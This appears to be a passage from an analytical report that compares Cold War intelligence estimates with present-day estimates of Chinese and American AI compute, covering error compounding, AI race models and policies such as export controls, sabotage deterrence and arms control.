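The three most accurate estimates in the historical table came from captured equipment or photographs, and the worst came from reasoning about what a rival's factories could produce. Physical evidence can still mislead if it doesn't directly show the quantity being estimated. London counted V-1 parts correctly, but the number of finished bombs was far lower. American intelligence knew the power supply of the Soviet uranium plants but not their efficiency. The estimate for Horinger has a similar weakness, because satellites can show its cooling equipment but not its chips.

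Counts of what already existed were also much better than forecasts. The agencies' count of Soviet ICBMs in mid-1964 was within 12% of the true number, but their forecast that year for 1970 was too low by a factor of two to three and a half. In a secret 1969 CIA article, *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*, Abbot Smith called the projection of numbers "the most precarious of all estimative exercises", especially more than two or three years ahead. Smith had spent 14 years as deputy to Sherman Kent, whose office drafted the NIEs. A 1972 review for the CIA's director, Richard Helms, similarly found that the 1967 estimates had been sound on what rivals could do at the time, while their forecasts of future forces were sometimes exactly right and sometimes far off.

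Estimates of Chinese compute mostly count what exists at the time, which helps their accuracy, but they go out of date quickly. China's official total grew 2.8-fold in the year to June 2026, so anyone who uses a year-old figure today is in effect making a forecast that assumes no growth.

Soviet missile silos were also easier to count than uranium in a guarded store. China's total looks hard to count by observing sites, because the three largest known data centres would hold less than a tenth of the chips that IFP estimates are in the country. But AI chips have few sellers, some of which publish accounts, so estimators can count many chips before they go out of sight. The high end of Zakaria's range for legal imports, which can be counted this way, is only 1.4 times the low end.

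### Why the errors leaned one way

The same agencies overestimated long-range weapons for years and then underestimated ICBMs for years. If they had only been unlucky, their errors would have fallen randomly on both sides of the truth. The historical cases suggest five causes, some of which push estimates up and others down.

Mirror imaging is easiest to see in the forecast of Soviet refuelling tankers. The American air force refuelled its bombers in flight, and the agencies, expecting the Soviets to do the same, made a forecast that was 12 times too high. The direction of the bias depends on how the two sides differ, and the same habit made forecasts of medium bombers too low. Corvino's estimate of Chinese business use of AI involves a little mirror imaging, since it multiplies American use by 40%, but Corvino does this openly and gives a range.

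Worst-case estimating tends to make estimates too high. In Smith's account, the 1961 overestimate of Soviet ICBMs probably rested mainly on the opinion of the best American missile experts about how many missiles a country could make in a given time after one successful test. The experts may have been right about that capacity, but the Soviets had decided not to use it. Similarly, the White House figure of "a few million" Huawei 910Cs for 2026 makes more sense as a limit on dies than as a forecast of finished chips.

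In August 1960, the US air force forecast 7.7 times as many Soviet missiles for mid-1963 as there turned out to be, the CIA 4.4 times as many, and the army and navy 2.2 times as many. Budget interests explain some of the disagreement and fit the order of the forecasts well, since the air force stood to gain most from a large Soviet force. But they can't explain why the army and navy, which had every reason to guess low, still guessed more than twice the true number, so all three forecasts must have shared some other mistake.

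The effect of Soviet deception on the estimates is harder to establish. In August 1969 Senator Thomas Dodd told the Senate that the missile gap had been a Soviet hoax that fooled American intelligence. Smith flatly denied this and said that the agencies had almost no hard information beyond the successful test of 1957. He was half right. The forecast of 500 missiles dates from December 1957, over a year before Khrushchev claimed mass production, so his claim cannot have produced it. But CIA analysts had accepted the claim as fact by June 1959, and it may have helped the forecast persist.

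The CIA ignored the false Soviet defence budget. Khrushchev's boast was probably more effective because American analysts already expected a large missile force. A similar expectation, the "myth of German invincibility", lay behind the Allied tank estimates.

Estimates lag behind events when analysts are reluctant to revise them. In 1958 Smith reviewed more than 80 National Intelligence Estimates on the Soviet Union from 1950 to 1957 and found three errors he considered truly serious. The agencies had missed the change in Soviet policy after Stalin's death, the Soviet move into the Middle East in 1955 and the upheavals in Eastern Europe in 1956. He concluded that the most important mistakes came largely from resistance to the idea that the Soviet bloc could change. In the 1960s the agencies, which already had Smith's explanation on file, issued four forecasts in a row that were too low for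 the Soviet ICBM force.

A lagging estimate is too low while the rival is growing and too high once it slows down. The CIA took about nine years to notice that Soviet weapons purchases had stopped rising, and it overestimated their growth during that time. If a stock grows 2.8-fold a year, as China's official total does, an estimate that is a year behind is 36% of the true figure.

### How errors combine

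Most of these estimates multiply several uncertain numbers together. Huawei's output from a given supply of wafers, for example, depends on the number of wafers, the share of dies that work and the share of chips that survive packaging. Suppose that an analyst's figure for each of the three is typically off by a factor of 1.5 in one direction or the other. If the errors have nothing to do with each other, a guess that is too high for one will often meet a guess that is too low for another. On a logarithmic scale, independent errors add up as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the typical error in the product is

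exp(√3 × ln 1.5) ≈ 2.0

If all three errors go the same way, nothing cancels:

1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 3.4

An analyst who thinks little of Chinese industry will probably assume few wafers, low yields and poor packaging, and end up with an estimate 0.3 times the true figure. One who is in awe of it will end up at 3.4 times the true figure. Each assumption looks moderate, and neither analyst need be aware of the bias. The errors can also be only partly correlated, and at a correlation of 0.5 the combined error is a factor of 2.7.

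The gap between independent and shared errors widens with the number of inputs. With six inputs instead of three, independent errors combine to a factor of 2.7 and shared errors to a factor of 11. If the Soviet bomber plant at Fili worked one shift instead of the assumed two, and the expected second plant never opened, those two wrong guesses alone would have multiplied the forecast by four.

Adding estimates is much less error-prone than multiplying them. A total of four equal parts, each typically off by a factor of 1.5, is off by only about 1.2 if the errors are independent, and by 1.5 if they all go the same way. The German tyre estimates are a small example. Ruggles and Brodie report that the estimate for truck and car tyres was 8% too low, the one for aircraft tyres was 8% too high, and the total was 6% too low. They tested their method on separate figures for each model and year because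 errors tend to balance out in long-run totals, which would have made the method look more accurate than it was.

Averaging several estimates reduces error only to the extent that they are independent. If three unrelated estimates are each off by a factor of 1.5, their average is off by a factor of about 1.26. If all three took their key number from the same supplier, the average is still off by a factor of 1.5, even though the estimates agree.

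Computer simulations have the same problem. A simulation that draws each input separately produces the narrower range, the one with the factor of 2, unless the modeller specifies that some errors are correlated. Epoch AI does this in places. For example, its model of Anthropic's compute assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the errors in the company's reported spending for 2024 and 2025. But a modeller can hardly put a number on a general belief that a rival is strong or weak, and such beliefs distorted the historical estimates most.

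### The agencies' attempts to score themselves

Starting in 1955, Kent's office and the American intelligence agencies reviewed old NIEs, usually six months to a year after finishing them, and wrote a page or two on how each had turned out. By 1962 they had completed about 150 of these "validity studies", covering more than 200 estimates.

Most of the studies concluded that the main judgements had held up. It is hard to know how much weight to give that conclusion, because the studies gave no scores, historians have found no common rule for what counted as correct, and the agencies that had contributed to an estimate also supplied the criticism of it. Sometimes the reviewers could not tell whether an estimate had been right. They found that the little new evidence on the missile estimates of 1954 and 1955 tended to support them but was too thin to judge them by. Within a few years the agencies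 made their largest error, also on missiles. Kent later wrote that his office was dismayed at how unconvincing the studies were, and relieved when the programme petered out.

Smith explained in 1969 why he had given up on calculating what share of the agencies' judgements were correct. The agencies had issued 1,200 to 1,500 estimates since 1950, containing at least 25,000 separate judgements. Most were easy, so he thought even a score of 95% would mean about as much as a professional baseball team's record against amateurs. Counting only the important judgements would make the score depend on the scorer's opinion of what was important. Some judgements could never be checked, such as forecasts of how a country would respond to an American action that the United States never took.

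The wording of the estimates also made them hard to score. "Probable" in an NIE was supposed to mean a chance of about 60 or 65%, so an estimate was not simply wrong if the event did not happen. A scorer can deal with this by collecting a few hundred such forecasts and checking whether about 60% came true, though Smith did not discuss this method. But much of an estimate's meaning was in its tone. The September 1962 NIE on Cuba never quite stated that the Soviets would probably keep missiles off the island, yet Smith admits that it left readers in no doubt of that view. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, remembered it as a prediction "without reservation".

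Numerical estimates are easier to score than verbal ones. Smith asks how far above 500 the actual number of a given Soviet missile would have to be before an estimate of 500 was wrong, and 510 probably would not be enough. A scorer can avoid that decision by reporting the error factor, here 500/510 or 0.98, and letting readers judge. The agencies could have done this at the time for anything they were later able to count.

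Senator Dodd had also complained that the agencies underestimated Soviet arms far more often than they overestimated them. Smith replied that some projections had been too low, some too high, some about right, and very few exactly right. He conceded that the ICBM forecasts had been too high for 1961 and much too low afterwards.

He ran one test of his own, checking whether NIEs had correctly predicted important new weapons and their timing. The agencies expected Soviet jet medium bombers in 1952, but they arrived in 1954. In 1959 the agencies expected the first working missile defence between 1963 and 1966, and the system around Moscow began operating in 1968. An October 1954 estimate gave 1960 as the earliest date for an ICBM, and the first became operational that year. In March 1953 the agencies thought the Soviets could test a hydrogen bomb by mid-1955, and the test took place in August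 1953.

Timing errors of about two years are small compared with the errors in quantity, probably because a new weapon must go through tests that outsiders can detect, while the number built depends on a decision they can't see. But Smith chose the examples, and he left out the NIE of December 1957, which made a good forecast worse by moving the expected date of the first ICBM earlier, to between mid-1958 and mid-1959.

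The agencies tried again later in the 1970s, scoring political forecasts for a year, but about half of the events never had a clear outcome. More recently Michael Morell, a former acting director of the CIA, said that the agency does track its judgements and that its scores resemble fielding percentages in baseball, which are usually above 95%. Smith had already accepted, for the sake of argument, that the agencies were right 95% of the time, but objected that most judgements are easy. His objection also applies to the new scores unless the CIA allows for difficulty.

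### Checks on estimates of AI compute

Outsiders can check their estimates of AI compute against a true figure only when a company publishes one. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the American AI company Anthropic, notes that AI labs rarely share data on their training runs. The earlier checks on chip sales gave error factors of 1.08 and 0.85 for two generations of Nvidia chips and 1.8 for Amazon's Trainium2.

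In December 2026 Anthropic provided a check on estimates of a related quantity, the computation used to train a model. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that outsiders generally overestimate the compute used to train Claude. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and some took far fewer. At full speed on 8-bit arithmetic, 10,000 H100s would do 10²⁶ operations in about two months. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), some of the models below that threshold set new performance records.

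Willison (2025) reproduces a commentator's note about an earlier correction of this kind, in which Anthropic told the commentator that Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

Replying on the forum LessWrong to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov revised an earlier estimate that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, or the work of some 50,000 H100s. If the models were under the limit of 10²⁶, that estimate was more than 3 times too high. The error in the number of chips is smaller if Anthropic was counting 16-bit operations, which take an H100 twice as long as the 8-bit ones Nesov had counted. Nesov now guesses about 25,000 H100s, assuming 16-bit arithmetic, a smaller model and less complete use of the chips than in the earlier calculation, which worked backwards from Anthropic's prices and profit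 margins. Nesov also points out that Anthropic's statement covers only most of its models, so the largest may well have exceeded the limit.

Estimators of training compute see the finished model but don't know how efficient the training was, so they guess too high. The error went the other way in the Soviet uranium case, where analysts guessed too low because they didn't know how efficient the plants had become. Corvino's demand-side estimate of China's chips also starts from the finished work, so it should tend to be too high for the same reason as the training estimates. The Anthropic case makes it a little more believable that DeepSeek honestly reported the compute for its V3 model, which Corvino had doubted. But McCandlish thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, and if so, estimates for other companies may be more accurate.

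OpenAI has disclosed the electric power of the computers it uses, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and about 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts the 2025 figure to 1.74 million H100 equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million, assuming that OpenAI's mix of chips follows Nvidia's sales. A separate calculation divides OpenAI's 2025 spending on cloud computing, $16.3 billion, by the rental price of a chip and gives 1.64 million.

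The two results are only 6% apart, but the same two methods give 384,000 and 506,000 for the end of 2024, a gap of 32%. The 2025 comparison alone would make the methods look far more accurate than they are. Epoch AI also gives a 10% chance that the power figure includes cooling and other overheads, in which case the 2025 total falls to little more than a million. Even if the power were known exactly, the estimate could therefore be off by a factor of about 1.7 without any attempt at concealment.

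The available power figure for Anthropic comes from its rival OpenAI, which told investors in a memo that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI treats this figure as possibly biased. It would put Anthropic's capacity at about three quarters of OpenAI's, though Anthropic spent only 42% as much on cloud computing that year. If Anthropic's compute were also 42% of OpenAI's, it would be about 730,000 H100e. However, two Amazon sites alone that appear to serve Anthropic account for 500,000 to 700,000 H100e, and Anthropic also rents many Nvidia and Google chips from Amazon and Google. OpenAI's figure is therefore probably more accurate than the spending-based estimate, despite OpenAI's interest in looking well ahead. But the evidence from the Amazon sites is not very firm, because Epoch AI has overestimated Amazon's chips before.

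Chinese chipmakers' documents could provide the most relevant check. Publicly traded companies such as Cambricon must publish their revenue, which estimators can compare with the number of chips they had assumed. However, Huawei is employee-owned and does not have to. The nine smaller makers in Zakaria's count supplied about 200,000 H100e, or 7% of the total, so even perfect accounts from all nine would barely change the total.

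The checks so far mainly test two of the historical causes of error, unknown efficiency and the habit of assuming that others work as one would expect. Of the four errors found by comparing estimates with sales or training figures, three were overestimates, which is too few to establish a general bias. The checks reveal almost nothing about deception and hidden stocks, because Nvidia, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic were keeping trade secrets, not hiding chips from a foreign government. The clearest known case of concealment, the TSMC dies that went to Huawei, would have made any estimate based on Chinese factories alone too low.

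## What estimates of rival compute do to an AI race

Governments act on estimates of a rival's strength long before anyone can check them. Twice in the last century, the United States sped up a dangerous weapons programme partly because it wrongly believed that a rival was ahead or soon would be.

### The German bomb and the missile gap

German chemists split the uranium atom in December 1938, and physicists who had fled from Hitler feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt. Nobody had an estimate of German progress, only hints such as a German ban on selling uranium from occupied Czechoslovakia. In 1942 German leaders decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war and kept the research small. The Americans did not know this, and in 1944 they spent 0.4% of their GDP on a bomb. *Uncertainty, Information,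 and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) quotes Einstein's later regret that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" if he had known the Germans would fail.

They also think fear of Germany made the project less careful. The physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and he privately urged the government to wait for more calculations and tests. His colleagues showed that ignition was unlikely, but some of them remained worried until after the first test.

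Fear of a German bomb does more to explain why the Manhattan Project began than why it continued. In late 1944 the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned that Germany had no bomb programme, and he left the project. No other scientist left for that reason. By then the project had factories and momentum, and the United States was still at war with Japan.

The missile gap had a more public start. In November 1957 a committee under Rowan Gaither, which President Eisenhower had asked to review nuclear policy, warned in a secret report that the Soviets could have a significant force of ICBMs by the end of 1959. Parts of the report leaked to the press. RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* blames the missile gap for arms race patterns that lasted throughout the Cold War.

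When US intelligence agencies dropped their estimate of a Soviet missile lead in September 1961, the United States had about 40 ICBMs and the Soviets had four. Within a few years the Americans had more than 1,000, most of them Minutemen. More than nine tenths of this build-up came after Washington knew it was ahead, although Emery-Xu and colleagues treat it as a case of a state taking risks because it thought it was behind. Desmond Ball, who wrote a detailed study of Kennedy's missile programme, attributed the size of the force mainly to political bargaining between the White House, the Pentagon and Congress. The false estimate probably still mattered, because Kennedy had campaigned on it and in March 1961 had ordered more capacity for making Minutemen.

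Historians also disagree about whether the American build-up caused the Soviet one. The rapid growth of the Soviet force after 1965 looks like a response. But the spy Oleg Penkovsky had warned of a large Soviet build-up in April 1961, when the American force was still tiny, and the Soviets kept building after the United States stopped in 1967.

Correcting the estimate may also have done harm. In October 1961 the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that the United States was far ahead, so Khrushchev could no longer bluff. Some historians think this was one of his reasons for sending missiles to Cuba the next year.

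### Does it help to know where a rival stands?

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, asked whether a race to build the first powerful AI would be safer if the teams knew more about each other. In their model, each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down:

score = capability − safety

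The team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to a loser, where e is the enmity between the teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. When μ is large, skill matters more than skimping on safety, because a team gains only one point by dropping every precaution.

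For two teams, the equilibrium levels of safety are as follows, up to a maximum of 1:

no team knows any capability, even its own: safety = μ ÷ 2e

each team knows only its own: safety = own capability ÷ (1 + e)

each team knows both: leader's safety = lead ÷ e

When each team knows both capabilities, the leader's safety depends on its lead. Suppose, for example, that e is 0.5 and the leader is 0.2 ahead, so it chooses a safety of 0.4. To overtake it, the rival would have to cut its own safety below 0.2, which would make winning worth less than 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win gives the rival a 40% chance of an outcome worth 0.5, for an expected value of 0.2, so it has no reason to overtake.

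The formulas give these risks of disaster:

| μ | e | No team knows anything | Each knows its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In this model, the race is always safest when the teams know neither their own capability nor each other's, because a team that cannot tell whether it is ahead gains little from taking risks. If each team knows only its own capability, the winner takes large risks only when both teams are weak. If each also knows the other's, the winner takes large risks whenever the race is close. Knowing both capabilities therefore makes the race more dangerous in most of the tabulated cases, but safer when enmity is low and the teams differ little in skill.

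Emery-Xu and colleagues dropped the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their version,

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × lead in score))

where m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if it is 6 and over 99% if it is 50. They illustrate low decisiveness with the early bomb project. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 that a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much extra effort would help, and physicists were still publishing their results.

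In their main example, public knowledge of both sides' capabilities makes the race safer when m is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. When luck plays a small part in the result, a small lead is worth taking risks for, so a leader who sees a rival close behind will cut corners. Even then, the difference in risk may be slight. For the same values of μ and e (1.44 and 0.9), Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, which leave out luck, give a risk of about 49.5% whether or not capabilities are public knowledge.

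Emery-Xu and colleagues compare the model with four historical races. In one, the space race, the Soviets publicly launched the first satellite, the Americans were close behind, and Eisenhower gave the American programme a higher priority. The cases fit the model reasonably well, but the modellers chose them as illustrations, so they don't test it.

Both models assume that a side knows either its rival's exact capability or only the range it could fall in, so neither covers a confident estimate that is wrong. In an invented example based on Armstrong and colleagues' model, e is 0.5 and the leader is really 0.4 ahead. The rival knows this and can see how careful the leader is.

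| Lead that the leader believes it has | Its safety | Winner | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (correct) | 0.8 | leader | 20% |
| 0.2 (rival overestimated) | 0.4 | leader | 60% |
| 0.5 (rival underestimated) | 1.0 | rival | about 40% |

A leader that overestimates its rival still wins but takes unnecessary risks. A leader that underestimates its rival takes full precautions, and the rival overtakes it by choosing a safety level just under 0.6.

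Newer work mostly suggests that seeing a rival clearly is valuable. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can slow down to let safety research catch up. At intermediate levels of disaster risk, both racing and mutual restraint can be stable. Restraint is harder to sustain if a firm's progress is temporarily hidden. If safety research advances at half the speed of an all-out effort and progress stays hidden for six months, a firm that races while its rival holds back gains three months of full-speed work before the rival sees anything. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

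A country that learns how far behind it is may not become more cautious. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who were behind chose unsafe development more often. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, by contrast, rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less.

### What Beijing can see

Beijing can estimate American compute much better than Washington can estimate China's, because American companies publish accounts and often boast about their data centres. Epoch AI used mostly public evidence, which Chinese analysts can also read, to estimate that Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025 and Meta about 2.3 million, and that xAI's two sites in Memphis held around 550,000. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026.

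Outsiders find it harder to see what the chips are used for. About half of Google's AI compute serves its cloud business, and Meta uses much of its own to choose what people see in their feeds. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million H100e, and the frontier labs inside Google and Meta perhaps another 2.4 million. An analyst in Beijing who assumed that all of the roughly 14 million H100e in the United States were used to build the most advanced models would overestimate that effort by a factor of two or more. Outsiders also can't see most of what companies' internal models can do.

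### Which policies can tolerate the error

Most American policy on Chinese AI relies on some belief about compute, so the estimates can be tested against the information each policy requires. The table converts Zakaria's range for China into a share of the world's 20 million H100e, a ratio between the American and Chinese stocks, and a time lag between them. It assumes that the United States has 72% of the world total and that its stock triples every year, as the world's did in 2025.

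| China's compute | Share of the world total | American lead | How long ago the United States had as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 million H100e | 9% | 8 to 1 | 23 months |
| 2.8 million H100e | 14% | 5 to 1 | 18 months |
| 4.8 million H100e | 24% | 3 to 1 | 12 months |

The United States would still have more compute than China even if the estimate for China were as far off as the worst underestimate in the historical cases, which was 0.29 times the true figure. China would then have about 9.7 million H100e, well below the American total. The size of the American lead is much less certain, with a range that covers eleven months of growth.

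Export controls rest on the belief that a shortage of chips holds China back. Chhabra (2025), speaking for Anthropic, told the Senate that access to advanced chips and the tools for making them was the most significant controllable factor in whether China could close the gap. The estimates can support a general policy of restricting chips, since a lead of 3 to 1 is as worth protecting as one of 8 to 1. They are less useful for judging a single rule, because even the 750,000 H100e that ten customers could add under the H200 licences is only a quarter of the width of Zakaria's range. A better test is the rule's effect on the channel it applies to, such as Nvidia's legal sales, which outsiders can count fairly well.

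Anthropic's essay *2028* (May 2026) argues for tighter controls to secure a US lead of 12 to 24 months in AI capabilities. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs, so it has a commercial interest in these controls in addition to the safety and security reasons it gives. The essay cites an analysis that Huawei will produce 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei will produce 880,000 H100e in 2026 is consistent with the first figure. If the world's stock of compute triples again, it will grow by 40 million H100e, and if Nvidia supplies between half and two thirds of that, Huawei's output will be 3 to 4% of Nvidia's. Even if Huawei made twice as much as Epoch AI estimates, it could not replace Nvidia soon.

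But Huawei's output is only part of China's compute. Anthropic also cites a study that puts the American advantage at about 11 to 1 if Washington tightens its restrictions. IFP estimates that China will have 4.6 million H100e at the end of 2026, which would make the advantage 6 to 1 if the American stock doubles during the year and 9 to 1 if it triples.

The goal of a 12 to 24 month lead is harder to check. The uncertainty about China's compute spans eleven months, so the estimates could hardly separate a 12-month lead from a 24-month one. Compute is also a poor guide to the gap between models. On Zakaria's figures China's compute was 12 to 23 months behind, but Anthropic says only that the best American models are thought to be at least several months ahead of China's. It attributes China's closeness to smuggled chips, data centres abroad and distillation, which means training a model on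 the outputs of a better one. Zakaria's count already includes smuggled and rented chips, so the difference must come from distillation, good researchers or something else that a count of chips leaves out.

Anthropic also expects a close race to weaken safety work, because companies would rush their releases and governments would hesitate to regulate. This fits Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a leader can take more precautions as its lead grows. The model doesn't cover how the leader uses its advantage afterwards, which is presumably what worries Beijing.

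Deterrence by sabotage needs different information. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that no great power will let a rival make an aggressive bid for dominance in AI, and that it would respond with anything from quietly degrading training runs to attacking data centres. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and recommends transparency about data centres to keep it stable.

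A government that threatens to sabotage a rival's AI data centres needs to know the size and purpose of particular sites far more than the country's total compute. Suppose it decides to act against any site above a certain size, and can estimate sites about as well as Epoch AI estimated Huawei's at Horinger. It could be 95% sure that a site was over the limit only if its estimate was at least 2.25 times the limit, and 95% sure that the site was under it only if the estimate was below 0.57 times the limit. A site that grew as fast as the record for the largest data centre would take about 14 months to pass through the range in between. Spies could narrow that range, but the threat of sabotage also gives the rival a reason to hide or scatter its chips, which would make the estimates worse.

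Arms control ranges from phone lines to limits on chips, and the modest measures don't require either side to know how many chips the other has. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The following week President Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). In November his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was still describing plans for the dialogue, in which the two countries would share testing methods and set up a direct channel for serious AI incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

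Limits on compute are far more demanding, because a cap on a national total needs an agreed starting figure. IFP recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute without the other side's help, and that the government use its dialogue with China to prepare for verification. It also wants to extend the American lead, to give Washington more time and leverage. An agreement could instead limit something easier to count than total compute, as SALT I did by limiting missile launchers but not warheads, which neither side could see.

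*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models how growing compute affects agreements to hold AI back. The timetable in its main example holds if a leader that breaks out of the agreement needs at least 15.5 months of full-speed progress to put the follower out of contention. An eleven-month uncertainty about the follower's compute is large compared with that threshold, although a month of progress is not the same as a month of compute growth.

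### Too high or too low

Overestimating a rival's compute can make a country start racing when nobody else is, and give the rival a reason to race too. It can also lead the country to accept risks it would otherwise refuse. Underestimating a rival can leave a country unprepared, as Germany was when it invaded the Soviet Union, or convince it that its export controls are working when they aren't.

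Overestimates can last longer than underestimates, which events such as a bomb test or a surprisingly good AI model often correct. Supporters of an overestimate can explain missing evidence as good concealment, and programmes started in response to it acquire jobs and budgets. The American missile force, for example, kept growing for years after the supposed missile gap had vanished.

The same overestimate can also support opposite policies. An official who believes Huawei can make a few million of its best chips a year might conclude that export controls have failed and that Nvidia may as well sell to China, which was roughly the White House's reasoning in December 2025. Another official might conclude that the United States should race harder.

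A planner who knows the costs of both errors can choose which figure to plan on. If each unit of overestimate costs a, and each unit of underestimate costs b, the best figure is the one that the truth has this chance of falling below:

b ÷ (a + b)

If overestimating and underestimating the rival would be equally harmful, the planner should use the median. If underestimating would be 19 times as harmful, the planner should use the figure with a 95% chance of being too high, which is 4.8 million H100e in Zakaria's range. This works only if the estimators have not already added a margin. If an agency plays it safe by reporting 4.8 million as its best estimate, and a planner then adds the same percentage margin, the country prepares for a rival with 8.2 million H100e, nearly three times Zakaria's middle figure.
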